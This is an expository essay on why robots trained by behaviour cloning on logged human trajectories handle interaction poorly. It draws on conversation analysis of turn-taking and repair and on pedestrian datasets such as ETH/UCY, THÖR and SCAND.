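# Why interactive behaviour resists learning from logged human trajectories

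## Copying people from recordings: the two fields and the question

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying examples of people performing it. The examples are often recordings, such as hours of human driving or the tracked positions of people crossing a station concourse. Copying is harder when the task involves other people, because they watch the system and adjust their behaviour in response. Sociologists have studied such mutual adjustment since the 1960s, and much of their work also starts from recordings.

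A small example contains most of the difficulty. Two people walk towards each other along a corridor. One steps to her right to make room just as the other steps to his left, so they are face to face again. They slow down, correct, and end up on the same side a second time. Then one waves the other through. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates this event. Each simulated walker plans a path, makes guesses about the other's path, and changes the plan when the risk of a collision seems too high. The guesses come from watching the other walker move, and a walker needs about half a second to register a change, so both can start a sidestep before either notices the other's.

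An observer looking at either person alone would find no mistake, because a step to the right is a good way to avoid someone who keeps going straight. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015) describe the hesitation as an error that the interaction itself generates. They used motion capture to record 17 pairs of walkers and confirmed the effect by comparing trials in which each walker had to judge what the other would do with trials in which the avoiding direction was fixed beforehand.

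Suppose an engineer has a thousand recordings of people passing in corridors and wants a robot to learn from them. In a head-on encounter each person must choose left or right, and *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) found that walkers tend to prefer one side. It explains this preference as a convention: passing goes more smoothly when both people favour the same side, so each person gains by doing what most others do. The robot could learn the local convention from the recordings, which would probably help. In Siebinga's simulations, clashes became rarer when both walkers expected to pass on the same side and more common when their expectations conflicted.

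The recordings would contain much less about what to do when the convention fails. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) tabulates 108 individual manoeuvres by people observed crossing in a narrow corridor. Of these, 99 followed the same sequence of a step aside, a slide and a rotation. Only three belonged to the pattern in which both people stayed on the same side after stepping and one stopped to wait.

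Clashes are scarce even when researchers look for them. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, had 45 pairs walk at each other along a taped corridor, 40 times per pair, with free choice of side. Mutual hesitation was too rare for them to calibrate their measure of it, so they had to add trials in which a screen showed each walker which way to go. Half of these trials sent both walkers to the same side. Even then, some pairs coordinated well enough that their paths never overlapped. Because people are very good at avoiding clashes, data on how they recover from them is hard to collect.

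### How a machine learns from a log

Textbooks describe the robot's problem in a handful of terms. In the scheme set out by Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, an agent makes one decision after another. At each step it observes a *state*, s, and selects an *action*, a. In the corridor, the state might consist of both walkers' positions, headings and speeds, and the action might be a change of velocity over the next fraction of a second. A *policy*, π, is the rule that leads from one to the other. It is usually a matter of probabilities, so π(a | s) stands for the probability of taking action a in state s. When an agent follows a policy through a whole episode, the result is a *trajectory*, a time-ordered record of situations and actions:

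τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T)

Here T is the *horizon*, the number of decisions in the episode. The *learner* is the system that copies behaviour, and the *expert* is the person or program it should copy. A *log*, or offline dataset, is a fixed collection of trajectories recorded before training began, so the learner cannot add to it.

The corridor also contains a *partner*, meaning any other person or agent whose behaviour responds to the learner's. The standard scheme doesn't represent partners separately. It treats everything outside the agent as the environment, which produces the next state, partly at random, from the current state and the agent's action. If a woman steps left because the robot has drifted right, the scheme models her step much as it would model the roll of a ball. This simplification is legitimate as long as her way of responding stays the same, but it may not,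 because the people in the log were responding to another person and the robot's partners will be responding to a robot.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to turn a log into a policy. It cuts the trajectories up into separate pairs, each consisting of a state and the action that the expert took in it. What remains is ordinary supervised learning, the method by which a program learns to label photographs from examples that people have already labelled. The state takes the place of the photograph and the expert's action takes the place of the label. The policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the logged action, and training adjusts θ to make the average loss over all M pairs as small as possible:

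minimise (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, π_θ(sⱼ))

For a continuous action such as a velocity, a common loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the logged one. For a choice among a few options, a common loss is −ln π(a | s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. If a walker in the log stepped right, the loss is about 0.1 for a policy that gave this step a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 for one that gave it 0.1. Over many similar passings, the average loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the log.

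The formula leaves out everything that happened after the action, including the partner's response, so a sidestep that led to a smooth pass counts the same as one that led to a clash. As Santana points out, the method also treats the pairs as independent, although consecutive actions in a trajectory are not.

Unlike a wrong label, which doesn't affect which photograph comes next, a wrong step changes where the walker is standing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervised learning normally assumes that training and test data come from the same source, and that imitation often breaks this assumption. The learner may reach situations that the expert's demonstrations never included. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, and it can grow as one error leads to the next.

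The alternative is to let the learner act during training. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the learner still copies an expert but acts under its own policy. The expert then gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and DAgger adds these answers to the training data. Both methods produce data about situations that the learner itself brings about, which a fixed log cannot do.

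They are also harder to use than logs, which is a good reason to want logs to be enough. Reinforcement learning requires a reward function, and Gammelli and colleagues note that a good one can be very hard to design. It also requires exploratory trials, which may be dangerous near people. DAgger requires an expert who is available to answer questions. Learning from an existing log requires none of these, and anyone who has the log can train on it again without putting a robot in front of a pedestrian.

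### Two traditions that study interaction

Ethnomethodology is the study of the practical, common-sense methods by which people understand their circumstances and act in them. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it, and his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* brought it wide attention. Clayman (2001) traces it to a gap in the work of Garfinkel's teacher Talcott Parsons, who explained social order by the values that people absorb as they grow up. Shared values might explain why two strangers both want to pass politely, but not how each works out, on the spot, what the other is doing.

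In his early studies, Garfinkel disrupted ordinary situations and watched how people restored order. In one demonstration, experimenters playing noughts and crosses rubbed out their opponent's mark and moved it before making their own. In another, people put yes-or-no questions to a counsellor whose answers, unknown to them, were set at random. People worked hard to make sense of what happened. Some reinterpreted the odd event as normal, some treated it as suspicious, and some decided that they were in a different kind of situation than they had assumed. Ethnomethodologists call conduct *accountable* when people produce it so that others present can see what they are doing. After these studies, most researchers in the field moved from staging disruptions to observing everyday conduct directly.

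Conversation analysis grew out of this work and focuses on how people organise talk and the conduct that goes with it. Harvey Sacks, a student and colleague of Garfinkel's, developed it with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. In his *Introduction* to Sacks's published lectures, Schegloff dates its first appearance to a walk in late winter 1964. Sacks had been studying calls to a suicide prevention centre in Los Angeles, where staff had trouble getting callers to give their names. In one call the staff member gave his name and offered help, and the caller replied that he couldn't hear. The staff member repeated his name and the caller repeated it back, but by then they had passed the point where the caller would normally have given his own. Sacks wondered whether saying he couldn't hear was a methodical way for the caller to avoid giving his name. If so, people organise talk in far finer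 detail than had been supposed.

Conversation analysts work only from audio and video recordings and detailed transcripts, because an idea like that cannot be checked from memory or notes. They can replay a moment as often as they need to and publish the transcript so that readers can judge the analysis. Researchers also use these methods to study behaviour other than talk. González-Martínez et al. (2017) studied hospital staff who check on each other while passing in a corridor and keep their paths close without letting them converge. Relieu, Félix and Watson discuss related research on people who walk together as a unit.

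Researchers often join the two traditions under the abbreviation EMCA. In *Reconfiguring HRI*, Pelikan recommends the approach for human-robot interaction and explains that the analyst looks for what the participants can observe and sets aside what someone may have privately intended. Pelikan gives the example of a robot programmed to beep when its battery is low. A passer-by finds it behind a pole, asks whether it is stuck, hears the beeps as a yes and lifts it free. For EMCA, the beeps worked as an answer because they came directly after a question, though an engineer might record a misunderstanding.

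Both fields start from recordings but use them for very different purposes. Behaviour cloning needs many examples and learns what is typical. In *Notes on methodology*, Sacks (1985) wanted to describe the "methods persons use in doing social life", and held that a single sequence of events could reveal a method that people use repeatedly.

The contrast is sharpest with rare cases. Pelikan recalls a study in which Schegloff found 499 telephone calls where the person answering spoke first, and one where the caller did. He examined the exception closely and found that the person answering had picked up and said nothing, so the caller had summoned them again, much as the ring had done. This was strong evidence for the rule that the answerer should speak first, because it showed what a caller does when the answerer fails to. A model that predicted "the answerer speaks first" every time would be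 right in 99.8 per cent of these calls, but it could not predict what the caller does when the answerer stays silent. A clash in a corridor is the same kind of case.

### The question

How far can a machine learn to interact with people from recordings of people interacting? The answer depends partly on what the recordings contain. A log of positions sampled several times a second shows both people sidestepping in the corridor, but not the hand wave that got them past each other. It also shows only what the partner did after the step the walker took, not what the partner would have done after a different one.

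Two things can go wrong when a policy trained on the log acts among people who respond to it. They are easy to confuse because both end with the robot in a situation that the log does not cover. First, the learner may make small errors and drift away from anything the expert did, which could happen even in an empty building. Second, people may treat the learner differently from the way the people in the log treated one another, for instance by stopping to stare at it. This could happen even if the learner copied the expert perfectly. A remedy for one problem may do little for the other.

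Interactive behaviour "resists" learning from logs in the sense that it is harder, though not impossible, to learn when the log has few examples of trouble and recovery, when no expert is available to answer questions, or when partners change their behaviour once the learner arrives. A log may well be enough where a convention is strong and the encounter is short. For example, a robot that had learned only which side people pass on would probably get through most corridors without incident.

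## How people coordinate from moment to moment

Two people who get in each other's way in a corridor have to work out who goes where while both are still moving. Similarly, people in conversation each have to judge what the other is doing and when to act on it. Talk is the best place to begin because EMCA's account is most detailed there, and other researchers have since timed and counted much of what the early analysts described.

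### Taking turns

In a conversation, one person usually talks at a time and the next starts with little delay, even though nobody fixes the order of speakers beforehand as the organisers of a formal debate do. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) proposed a short set of rules that would produce this pattern.

A speaker builds a turn out of units, each of which may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Listeners can usually foresee roughly what it will take to complete the unit. EMCA researchers call conduct *projectable* when it allows others to foresee what is coming in this way. The end of a unit is a place where someone else may take over. At the first such place in a turn, the rules apply in this order:

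1. If the speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak next.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue.
4. If the speaker does continue, the first three rules apply again at the next possible ending, and so on until somebody else takes over.

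Because of this order, a speaker who wants a particular person to reply has to select them before the first possible ending, after which anyone may come in. Someone who wants to come in uninvited has to start right at that ending, or the speaker may carry on. Anyone who might want to speak next therefore has to follow each turn to its end, if only to find out whether it selects somebody else.

The same rules explain where people talk over each other. If the first starter gets the turn, two people who both want it will sometimes start together. Overlap also occurs when a speaker keeps talking after the turn could have ended. In one of the recordings, a speaker asks, "What's yer name again please sir", and the man being asked starts giving his name before the polite ending is over. Overlaps like this are good evidence that listeners project when a turn will end, since a listener who waited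 for silence would never cause one.

Sacks and colleagues argue that a listener helps determine how long a speaker's turn lasts, rather than merely recognising where it ends. A turn often runs on because nobody took over at the first opportunity. This complicates behaviour cloning, which attributes each logged action to one expert, because the length of a recorded turn depends partly on whether another person held back.

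### How one turn bears on the next

Many turns come in pairs, such as a question and an answer, a greeting and a return greeting, or an offer and an acceptance or refusal. Schegloff and Sacks call these *adjacency pairs* in *Opening up Closings* (1973). Different speakers produce the two parts, one directly after the other, and the first part limits what can properly come second. Once a speaker has recognisably asked a question, they should stop at the first point where their turn could end, and the other person should answer.

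People notice when the second part doesn't come. Schegloff and Sacks quote a speaker's story about a man who was arranging a visit to San Francisco. His hosts were paying for his room, and he asked them to reserve one for his parents too. There was a deep silence at the other end, and he added that his parents would pay for their own. The hosts were due to reply, so the silence counted as theirs. He treated it as a problem with his request, which he then changed.

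The position of an utterance can also determine what it does. In an example from Levinson's *Natural Forms of Purposeful Interaction among Humans*, a customer asks for a bottle of beer, the seller asks whether the customer is twenty-one, the customer says no, and the seller says no. Because of their positions, the first "no" answers the question about age and the second refuses the sale. The question and answer about age are nested between the request for beer and its refusal, and Levinson reports that natural conversations contain at least six layers of such nesting.

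Schegloff and Sacks hold that people in a conversation constantly face the question "why that now" about what others say. An "O.K." at the end of a topic, for example, can be an offer to end the conversation. If the other person also says "O.K.", the two can move towards goodbye, but the other person may instead bring up something new. In one conversation with an eighty-five-page transcript, the first such offer came on page twenty.

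A learned policy must therefore base its actions on a state that includes enough of what came before. A policy whose state held only the last word could not distinguish the two uses of "no". This requirement is demanding, but it isn't an objection to logs themselves, because a recording of the whole exchange contains the sequence.

Speakers also fit what they say, including their choice of words and topics, to the person they are talking to. Sacks and colleagues call this *recipient design*. A woman who tells a friend that "Sibbie's sister" has had a baby has chosen a description that will work only if the friend knows Sibbie. Copying what an expert said to one partner may therefore be a mistake with another.

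A reply shows how the person replying understood the previous turn. In one recording, a speaker asks which ones are closed and which are open, and the other points and says that most of them are. The pointing reveals a misunderstanding, which the first speaker corrects straight away by explaining that the question was about the roads, not the shelters. Analysts can use the same evidence. They look at what the next speaker took a turn to mean instead of guessing its meaning themselves, a method Sacks and colleagues call a "proof procedure".

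"Proof" is a strong word, because a reply shows the understanding that someone displayed, which may differ from the one they had. For example, the suicide prevention caller who said he couldn't hear may have heard clearly. The procedure is still useful for studying coordination, because the staff member, too, could act only on what the caller displayed.

### Repair

People often have trouble speaking, hearing or understanding, and the practices they use to deal with it are called *repair*. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks prefer this word to "correction" because often there is no mistake to correct, as when a speaker stops to search for a name.

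People repair trouble in conversation at regular points. Speakers usually fix their own trouble within the same turn, often after a cut-off word or an "uh". They may also fix it just after the turn, or after a reply shows that something went wrong. Listeners mostly wait for the turn to end and begin a repair in the next one. They may say "What?", ask "Who?" or "Where?", repeat the part that puzzled them, or offer a guess that begins "You mean". Most of these responses point out the trouble and leave the first speaker to fix it.

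Sacks and colleagues print a four-turn exchange that shows how the parts work together. A clerk at a desk asks a caller, "What is your last name Loraine". By asking, the clerk selects her as the next speaker and makes an answer due. The question could have ended just before "Loraine", and the transcript marks her answer as overlapping the clerk's turn. She says only "Dinnis", which is enough because the question has already made clear that a single word would be her answer.

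The clerk says "What?", which selects Loraine to speak again and postpones whatever the clerk would have done with the name. It signals a problem without identifying it. Loraine could have spelled the name or asked what the clerk meant, but she repeats "Dinnis", treating the problem as one of hearing. That is reasonable, since she and the clerk may have been talking at the same time. If she had guessed wrong, the clerk could have made that clear in the next turn.

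Each turn after the first is both a response to the previous one and a signal about what should follow, so it would be hard to score any of them alone. "Dinnis" is an equally good answer to the question and to "What?", but for different reasons, and a supervised learner is trained on the same output in both cases.

Levinson puts the rate of listener-initiated repair at about once every 80 seconds in any language, or about 45 times in an hour of talk. Clashes between people passing in corridors are so rare that researchers had to stage them. An ordinary recording of conversation should therefore give a learner far more examples of trouble and recovery than one of people passing each other. Competence in talk includes dealing with such trouble, and a policy that could produce only smooth exchanges would get stuck within minutes.

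### Why short gaps require prediction

The 1974 rules imply that people everywhere should keep the gaps between turns short. Anthropologists had reported large cultural differences in timing, so Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009). They used video recordings of natural conversation to time the interval between yes-or-no questions and their responses.

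The gaps between questions and answers were very short, averaging 208 milliseconds overall according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which summarises the results. Averages for single languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. People responded sooner when their answer confirmed what the questioner had suggested, and when the questioner was looking at them. Gaps after other kinds of turn seem to be similar in length. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that in Dutch the gaps after questions did not differ significantly from those in a random sample of turn changes.

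The typical gap between turns in conversation is 200 milliseconds, which is too short to compose a reply. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) compares this gap with laboratory studies in which speakers took more than 600 milliseconds to produce speech. Levinson puts the time for a simple clause at about 1,500 milliseconds. To reply after a typical gap, someone must therefore start preparing a one-word answer at least 400 milliseconds before the other person finishes, and a clause about 1,300 milliseconds before. The listener has to work out what kind of reply is needed while the other person is still speaking.

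Listeners must often also predict when the turn will end. People need at least about 200 milliseconds to respond to a signal they expect, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. A listener with a reply ready could just about achieve a gap of that length by reacting to the end of the turn, but the Japanese average is too short for that. So is the average of 59 milliseconds found in a newer study of 24 languages, which *Human turn-taking development* cites.

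Experiments support the idea that people prepare their replies early. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes one in which people answered quiz questions. The crucial clue, such as "007" in a question about James Bond, came early in some questions and at the end in others. People answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when it came early, so they had evidently begun to plan while still listening. In another experiment, people took little more than 200 milliseconds to answer questions with predictable endings, such as "Are dogs your favourite animal?"

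Levinson and Torreira found a median turn length of 1,227 milliseconds in English telephone calls, which is puzzling if people must start planning a clause 1,300 milliseconds before they say it. In more than half of those turns, the listener would have to begin planning a reply before the other person had started to speak.

Meyer offers several possible explanations. Speakers can begin with an easy word such as "Well" and plan the rest as they go. Some short turns may also be fragments of longer ones that the software split up. When Corps, Knudsen and Meyer rejoined such fragments in a small set of German conversations, the median turn grew from about one second to 3.4 seconds. Brief encouragements such as "uhu", which need little planning and call for no reply, made up 23 per cent of the segments.

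The laboratory figures may also be too high for ordinary talk. *Word frequency and cognitive effort in turns-at-talk* points out that pictures in naming experiments appear without the context that a turn in conversation has. Listeners also don't always plan as early as they can. In another experiment that Meyer reviews, people who could see well in advance what they would have to describe waited to plan until their partner had nearly finished. The evidence for prediction is strong, but it is still uncertain how much of a reply people usually have ready when they start to speak.

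The universal pattern also allows for local differences. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that 62 answers in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, came after an average of 0.75 seconds. That is longer than in any of the ten languages that Stivers and colleagues measured, though the paper advises caution about the comparison because the methods differed. Meyer notes that an unusually long gap can express reluctance to accept a request. A 0.75-second pause might therefore be ordinary in Garrwa but sound like the start of a refusal in Japanese, so a policy trained on one community's recordings could send the wrong signal in another.

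Signed conversation shows the same typical gap of about 200 milliseconds between turns, so the pattern doesn't depend on sound. Repair also seems to be similar across languages. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, compared conversations in three Tai dialects with English ones and found the same kind of repair in both.

### Walking among others

Pedestrians must also predict each other's movements. Siebinga's simulated walkers needed half a second to notice a change of course. In that time, two people walking towards each other at an ordinary 1.3 metres per second get 1.3 metres closer. Each needs to see early where the other is heading, and each can help by making their own direction obvious.

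In the classic EMCA study of the subject, *Notes on the art of walking*, Ryave and Schenkein (1974) asked how people on a busy street get from place to place with so little disruption and hardly ever bump into each other. They called this the "navigational problem". Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) emphasise in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* that it is a practical problem every pedestrian solves all the time.

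Part of the solution is that people can see who is with whom. In Ryave and Schenkein's account, walking together is something that people actively do and that others recognise. Two friends keep it up by adjusting their pace and the distance between them. *Mediated pedestrian mobility* (Laurier, Brown and McGregor, 2016), which reviews this work, reports that people walking alone also manage their movements carefully, so that nobody sees them as following or joining a stranger. A man who is level with a stranger and walking at the same speed may hurry a little or drop back. He isn't about to hit anyone, so a policy that learned only to avoid collisions would probably not do the same.

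Lee and Watson studied street markets, crowded stairways and people boarding trains in the early 1990s. They used the term *flow-files* for the streams that walkers form by positioning themselves relative to one another and their surroundings. A newcomer can find a path by fitting into one. Lee and Watson also described a moral side to walking in these streams, since walkers are answerable for their pace and prefer to disturb others' movement as little as possible. They objected to the common description of public space as a world of strangers, because people there routinely see one another as much more than strangers.

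Later researchers, among them the linguist Lorenza Mondada, studied how people who are already together adjust to one another, for example when a group sets off or moves on to the next thing. Laurier and colleagues explain that several of these studies add "why that here" and "where next" to the question "why that now". A person's position changes what they can see and do, and their companions take this into account. Others also respond differently to a group depending on what it is doing. The same people may be visitors among a museum's exhibits, shoppers in its shop and diners in its restaurant queue.

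In one case from De Stefani's study of supermarket shoppers, a man tells his companion that he is going to get the bread by himself and starts to walk away. The companion says nothing but walks along beside him, and they choose the bread together. By joining him, the companion turns a solo errand into a shared one, so anyone who stopped the recording after the announcement would misjudge what happened. The case shows that walking can serve as a reply, though not how often people use it that way.

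### Plans and situated actions

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman brought these ideas into the design of machines. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, she distinguished between a plan, which describes a course of action, and the action itself, which people work out in the circumstances they meet. Plans are useful, but they cannot specify everything that carrying them out will require. In her study of photocopiers, as Reeves and colleagues recall, she contrasted the assumptions designers had built in about how users would proceed with what users did at the machine.

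Laurier and colleagues, for example, filmed two American tourists on their way to lunch. Before they set out, one of them used a map on her phone to choose a route and picked out some street names and underground stations to look for. On the way, the pair realised they had made a mistake and stopped to correct it using the map. The plan helped them check their progress, but they had to work out where they were and what to do next as they went along.

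Suchman's argument is stronger against a fixed script than against a learned policy. A policy chooses each action based on the current state, so it can respond to events that nobody planned for. But it is still limited to the information in that state and to what its training has prepared it for. The tourists could stop, look around and talk it over, whereas a policy that received only positions and speeds could not interpret a street name.

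### Findings and commitments

Anyone with suitable recordings can check whether new speakers tend to start at possible endings, or whether listeners wait until the next turn to begin a repair. The 1974 paper illustrated its model with excerpts from a larger collection rather than counting cases, and Sacks and colleagues expected the model to be wrong or incomplete in several respects. Later measurements have mostly supported it. Levinson and Torreira, for example, found that two or more people were speaking at once in less than 5 per cent of the speech stream.

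Turn-taking was less orderly in the German recordings, where Meyer reports that 24 per cent of the segments came from stretches of parallel talk and 9 per cent of the turns fell entirely within someone else's. The recordings were a small set of casual conversations, and she expects less parallel talk in formal ones, so "one at a time" may describe some settings better than others.

Other EMCA claims are decisions about how to study people. Schegloff and Sacks started by assuming that conversation is orderly first of all for the people taking part, and they believed their research bore this out. It is hard to imagine a recording that would refute the assumption, because an analyst who finds no order can always look more closely. Reeves and colleagues choose to study the street as its members see it. They see no benefit in imposing order from outside by counting crowd activity or watching people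 from above.

A log of tracked positions is such a view from above. If Reeves and colleagues are right, it is poor material for understanding what pedestrians are doing. It could still be good for predicting where they will go, and the crowd experiments that revealed a preferred side for passing relied on such measurements. The research on response gaps also relied on imposed categories and counting, and its results supported the account that Sacks and colleagues had reached by close reading. An engineer can accept the findings about recordings without accepting that only insiders' categories matter.

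A model that predicts answers after questions has learned a regularity. EMCA researchers make a stronger claim about rules: the person asked has an obligation to answer, so somebody is responsible when no answer comes. Recordings can show the consequences of this obligation. The man arranging his parents' hotel room changed his request when he got no answer, which he would have had no reason to do if people treated a missing answer as merely unusual. A model trained on many such sequences could in principle learn what people do when no answer comes, provided the recordings preserved the silence, its length and whose turn it was to speak.

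## What a trajectory log keeps and what it leaves out

Conversation analysts worked out how turn-taking and repair operate by studying recordings. If an analyst can learn from a recorded telephone call how two people adjust to each other, a recording of two pedestrians should contain their adjustments too, and a machine should be able to learn from enough of these recordings.

Recordings do show people adjusting to each other, but an analyst and a learner need different things from them. Analysts keep the audio and video and return to them when a transcript omits something, whereas a trajectory log often holds only positions. Analysts explain how one course of events unfolded, while a learner has to choose its next step and so needs to know what would follow from each step it could take. Schegloff could learn a great deal from one odd telephone call among 500, but that call would hardly affect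 a loss averaged over all of them.

Better sensors can restore much of the missing sound and picture. They can't add responses that nobody made or trouble that never arose.

### From people to coordinates

Much research on predicting pedestrians relies on ETH and UCY, two sets of video recordings of people walking across campuses and through pedestrian zones. Researchers marked each person's position on the ground and built a standard test from these positions. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) describe the usual settings in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. A program receives a person's last 8 positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and must predict the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. The positions are 0.4 seconds apart, twice the typical gap between turns in conversation, so a glance or a brief hesitation can begin and end between two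 of them.

The standard test uses only positions, even though some datasets record more. *THÖR* (Rudenko, Kucner and colleagues, 2019) compares eleven earlier collections of human trajectories. Among these, ETH marks who was walking with whom and where people were heading, and UCY includes gaze. Only one of the other nine marks groups, and none gives destinations or gaze.

A passer-by can tell from how people stand and where they look that they are queuing and will probably move apart for someone who needs to get through. A log of coordinates leaves out posture and gaze, so the queue appears in it as a row of points, much like a row of bollards.

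The purpose of a place affects people's paths, so a log that omits the place can mislead a learner. Schöller and colleagues trained a simple neural network on four of the five ETH and UCY scenes and tested it on the fifth, Hotel, where its predictions were off by an average of 1.59 metres. Most people in the training scenes had walked horizontally across the picture, while most people in Hotel walked vertically. The network had learned the direction in which people walked without any information about why they walked that way. When the researchers gave it only relative movements and rotated the training paths at random, the error fell to 0.30 metres.

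A log can reveal a good deal about how people use a place, and such habits can be useful to a model applied in that same place. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that groups recorded paths and predicts which of several transition points a person will reach next. The person's final destination was among its predictions 95 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for a model in which people keep their current velocity.

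Richer recordings would help, but tracking people is hardest when they are close together. For *Face versus Body Tracking for Human–Robot Interaction*, Wenninger and Skantze (2026) recorded about half an hour of video through the camera of a stationary robot as people talked to it or walked past. A standard body-tracking program gave someone the wrong identity 78 times, or about once every 23 seconds. Giving it the correct outline of every body reduced the errors only to 71, because the main difficulty was recognising people again after they had been blocked from view by others or had left the picture. An improved system still made 40 such errors. The standard datasets for testing trackers contain few crowded encounters at close range, so tests on them rarely reveal the problem. A log made with such a tracker would probably be least reliable when people were interacting most closely.

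### Responses that never happened

A log shows how others responded to the action someone took, but not how they would have responded to a different one. If a woman stepped right to avoid an oncoming man, a learner with thousands of recorded encounters might try to estimate what would have happened had she stepped left by looking at similar encounters in which someone did. This would work well if people chose sides at random, but they choose partly by watching each other. Someone who steps left has often seen the other person start towards his own left, so the log will contain many steps to the left that led to easy passings. The same step could cause a clash with a man who was moving to his right. If the log leaves out the small movement that revealed the man's direction, the learner can't tell the two situations apart and will overestimate how well stepping left works.

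Conversation analysts face the same limit, but it matters less to their work. They can describe how Loraine and the clerk dealt with the trouble from what the two of them did, without knowing what the clerk would have said if Loraine had spelled her name instead of repeating it.

THÖR, the dataset that Rudenko and colleagues recorded themselves, contains an extreme case. In some sessions, a small robotic forklift circled a laboratory while people walked about. It followed a fixed path and never changed speed for anyone. The recordings show people making detours around it, alone and in groups. In one sequence, a person making a detour crosses in front of someone else, who has to slow down, so the robot affects a person who was not in its way. Because the robot never gave way, the log doesn't show how people would have responded if it had.

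Varying the robot's behaviour while people were there to respond would have produced some of the missing responses. Adding sensors is a different remedy because it doesn't change how the robot acts.

### Smooth passing and little trouble

The scarcity of clashes in corridors fits a wider pattern. Rudenko and colleagues measured how sharply people's paths curved over four-second stretches. In the Hotel scene from ETH, most people walked nearly straight, with an average curvature of 0.18 per metre, which corresponds to a circle with a radius of about 5.6 metres.

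Researchers can stage more complicated encounters. For THÖR, they put an obstacle in the middle of the room, gave people goals on different sides of it and assigned them roles. Some walked in groups and drew a card at each goal that told them where to go next, two carried boxes, and an inspector went round scanning codes on the walls and furniture. The average curvature rose to 1.9 per metre, though it varied enormously. In about an hour, people overtook, cut in front of each other, stopped to let large groups pass and queued for goals that others had reached first. But they were carrying out a task for researchers instead of going about their own business.

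A third dataset, SCAND, comes from everyday surroundings but still has few examples of some kinds of encounter. In *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues describe how four people used joysticks to drive two robots around the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers labelled each of the 138 trajectories with the kinds of interaction it contained. The label for moving with the flow of traffic appears 74 times, the label for passing a group in conversation 38 times, the label for overtaking 14 times and the label for crossing a queue only six times.

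The drivers were also trying to be considerate. Each time a driver saw trouble coming and slowed down early, the log recorded how to prevent the problem but not how to recover from it. A policy that copies these drivers therefore has few examples of what to do once it is in someone's way.

### Whom the people were responding to

The three datasets also differ in what the people in them were facing, which matters if people treat robots differently from other pedestrians.

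| Log | What people were responding to | How much it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | Other pedestrians | 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes |
| SCAND | A robot that a person was driving | 8.7 hours and 25 miles of driving |
| THÖR | Other participants and, in some sessions, an autonomous robot | Just over an hour, with the robot moving for about 27 minutes |

The ETH and UCY datasets show how pedestrians respond to each other. A robot could learn local conventions from them, but this assumes that people will respond to it as they would to another pedestrian. The robot would also need a way to do on wheels what a person does by turning a shoulder.

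SCAND avoids the second difficulty, because the drivers' commands are actions that a robot can perform. People in the recordings were also responding to a robot, although a human driver decided what it did. The driver could recognise a queue, see that someone was about to leave a conversation, or notice a wave. The robots' cameras and laser scanners recorded much of the scene, but the dataset does not mark where the people are. A learner has to find them in the raw data and work out which of their movements the driver was reacting to.

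THÖR is the only one of the three in which people met a robot that no person was driving, but it doesn't show how people treat autonomous robots in general. Its participants had advantages that someone who meets an unfamiliar delivery robot on a pavement does not. The researchers told them to be careful because the forklift would not stop for anyone, and limited it to 0.34 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. The forklift also projected its intended path onto the floor. In EMCA's terms, this made its movements highly projectable, so people could plan their detours early.

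A log of this kind cannot show how people will respond to a policy that does not exist yet. SCAND comes closest if the finished policy drives much as SCAND's drivers did and people react to it the same way. Both conditions need testing with the policy itself.

### Scoring a robot by its distance from the demonstration

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, used SCAND to define good behaviour. They call a robot's behaviour *socially compliant* if its path stays close to the one that the human driver took in the same situation. To test a navigation program, they played back the recorded sensor data and gave the program a goal ten metres further along the driver's path. They then compared the path it planned, A, with the driver's path, B, using the Hausdorff distance:

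d(A, B) = max { max_{a∈A} min_{b∈B} ‖a − b‖, max_{b∈B} min_{a∈A} ‖a − b‖ }

The score is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other path. The planned path is compliant if the score is less than a chosen threshold, such as one metre.

Raj and colleagues tested four geometric planners, which calculate a route around obstacles without learning from examples. Three had features for moving among people. The fourth, a widely used program called move_base, had none but matched the drivers best, staying within a metre of their paths in over 80 per cent of situations. In about 5 per cent, the planners were more than three metres from the drivers' paths. The researchers examined 50 of these cases and found that many required more sophisticated reasoning. In one, people were standing in line across the robot's route, and the robot should have approached carefully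 and expected them to make room.

They also trained a policy by behaviour cloning. It matched the drivers better than move_base did on held-out SCAND recordings. On new demonstrations staged in a laboratory, it did much worse than before, while move_base did as well as before.

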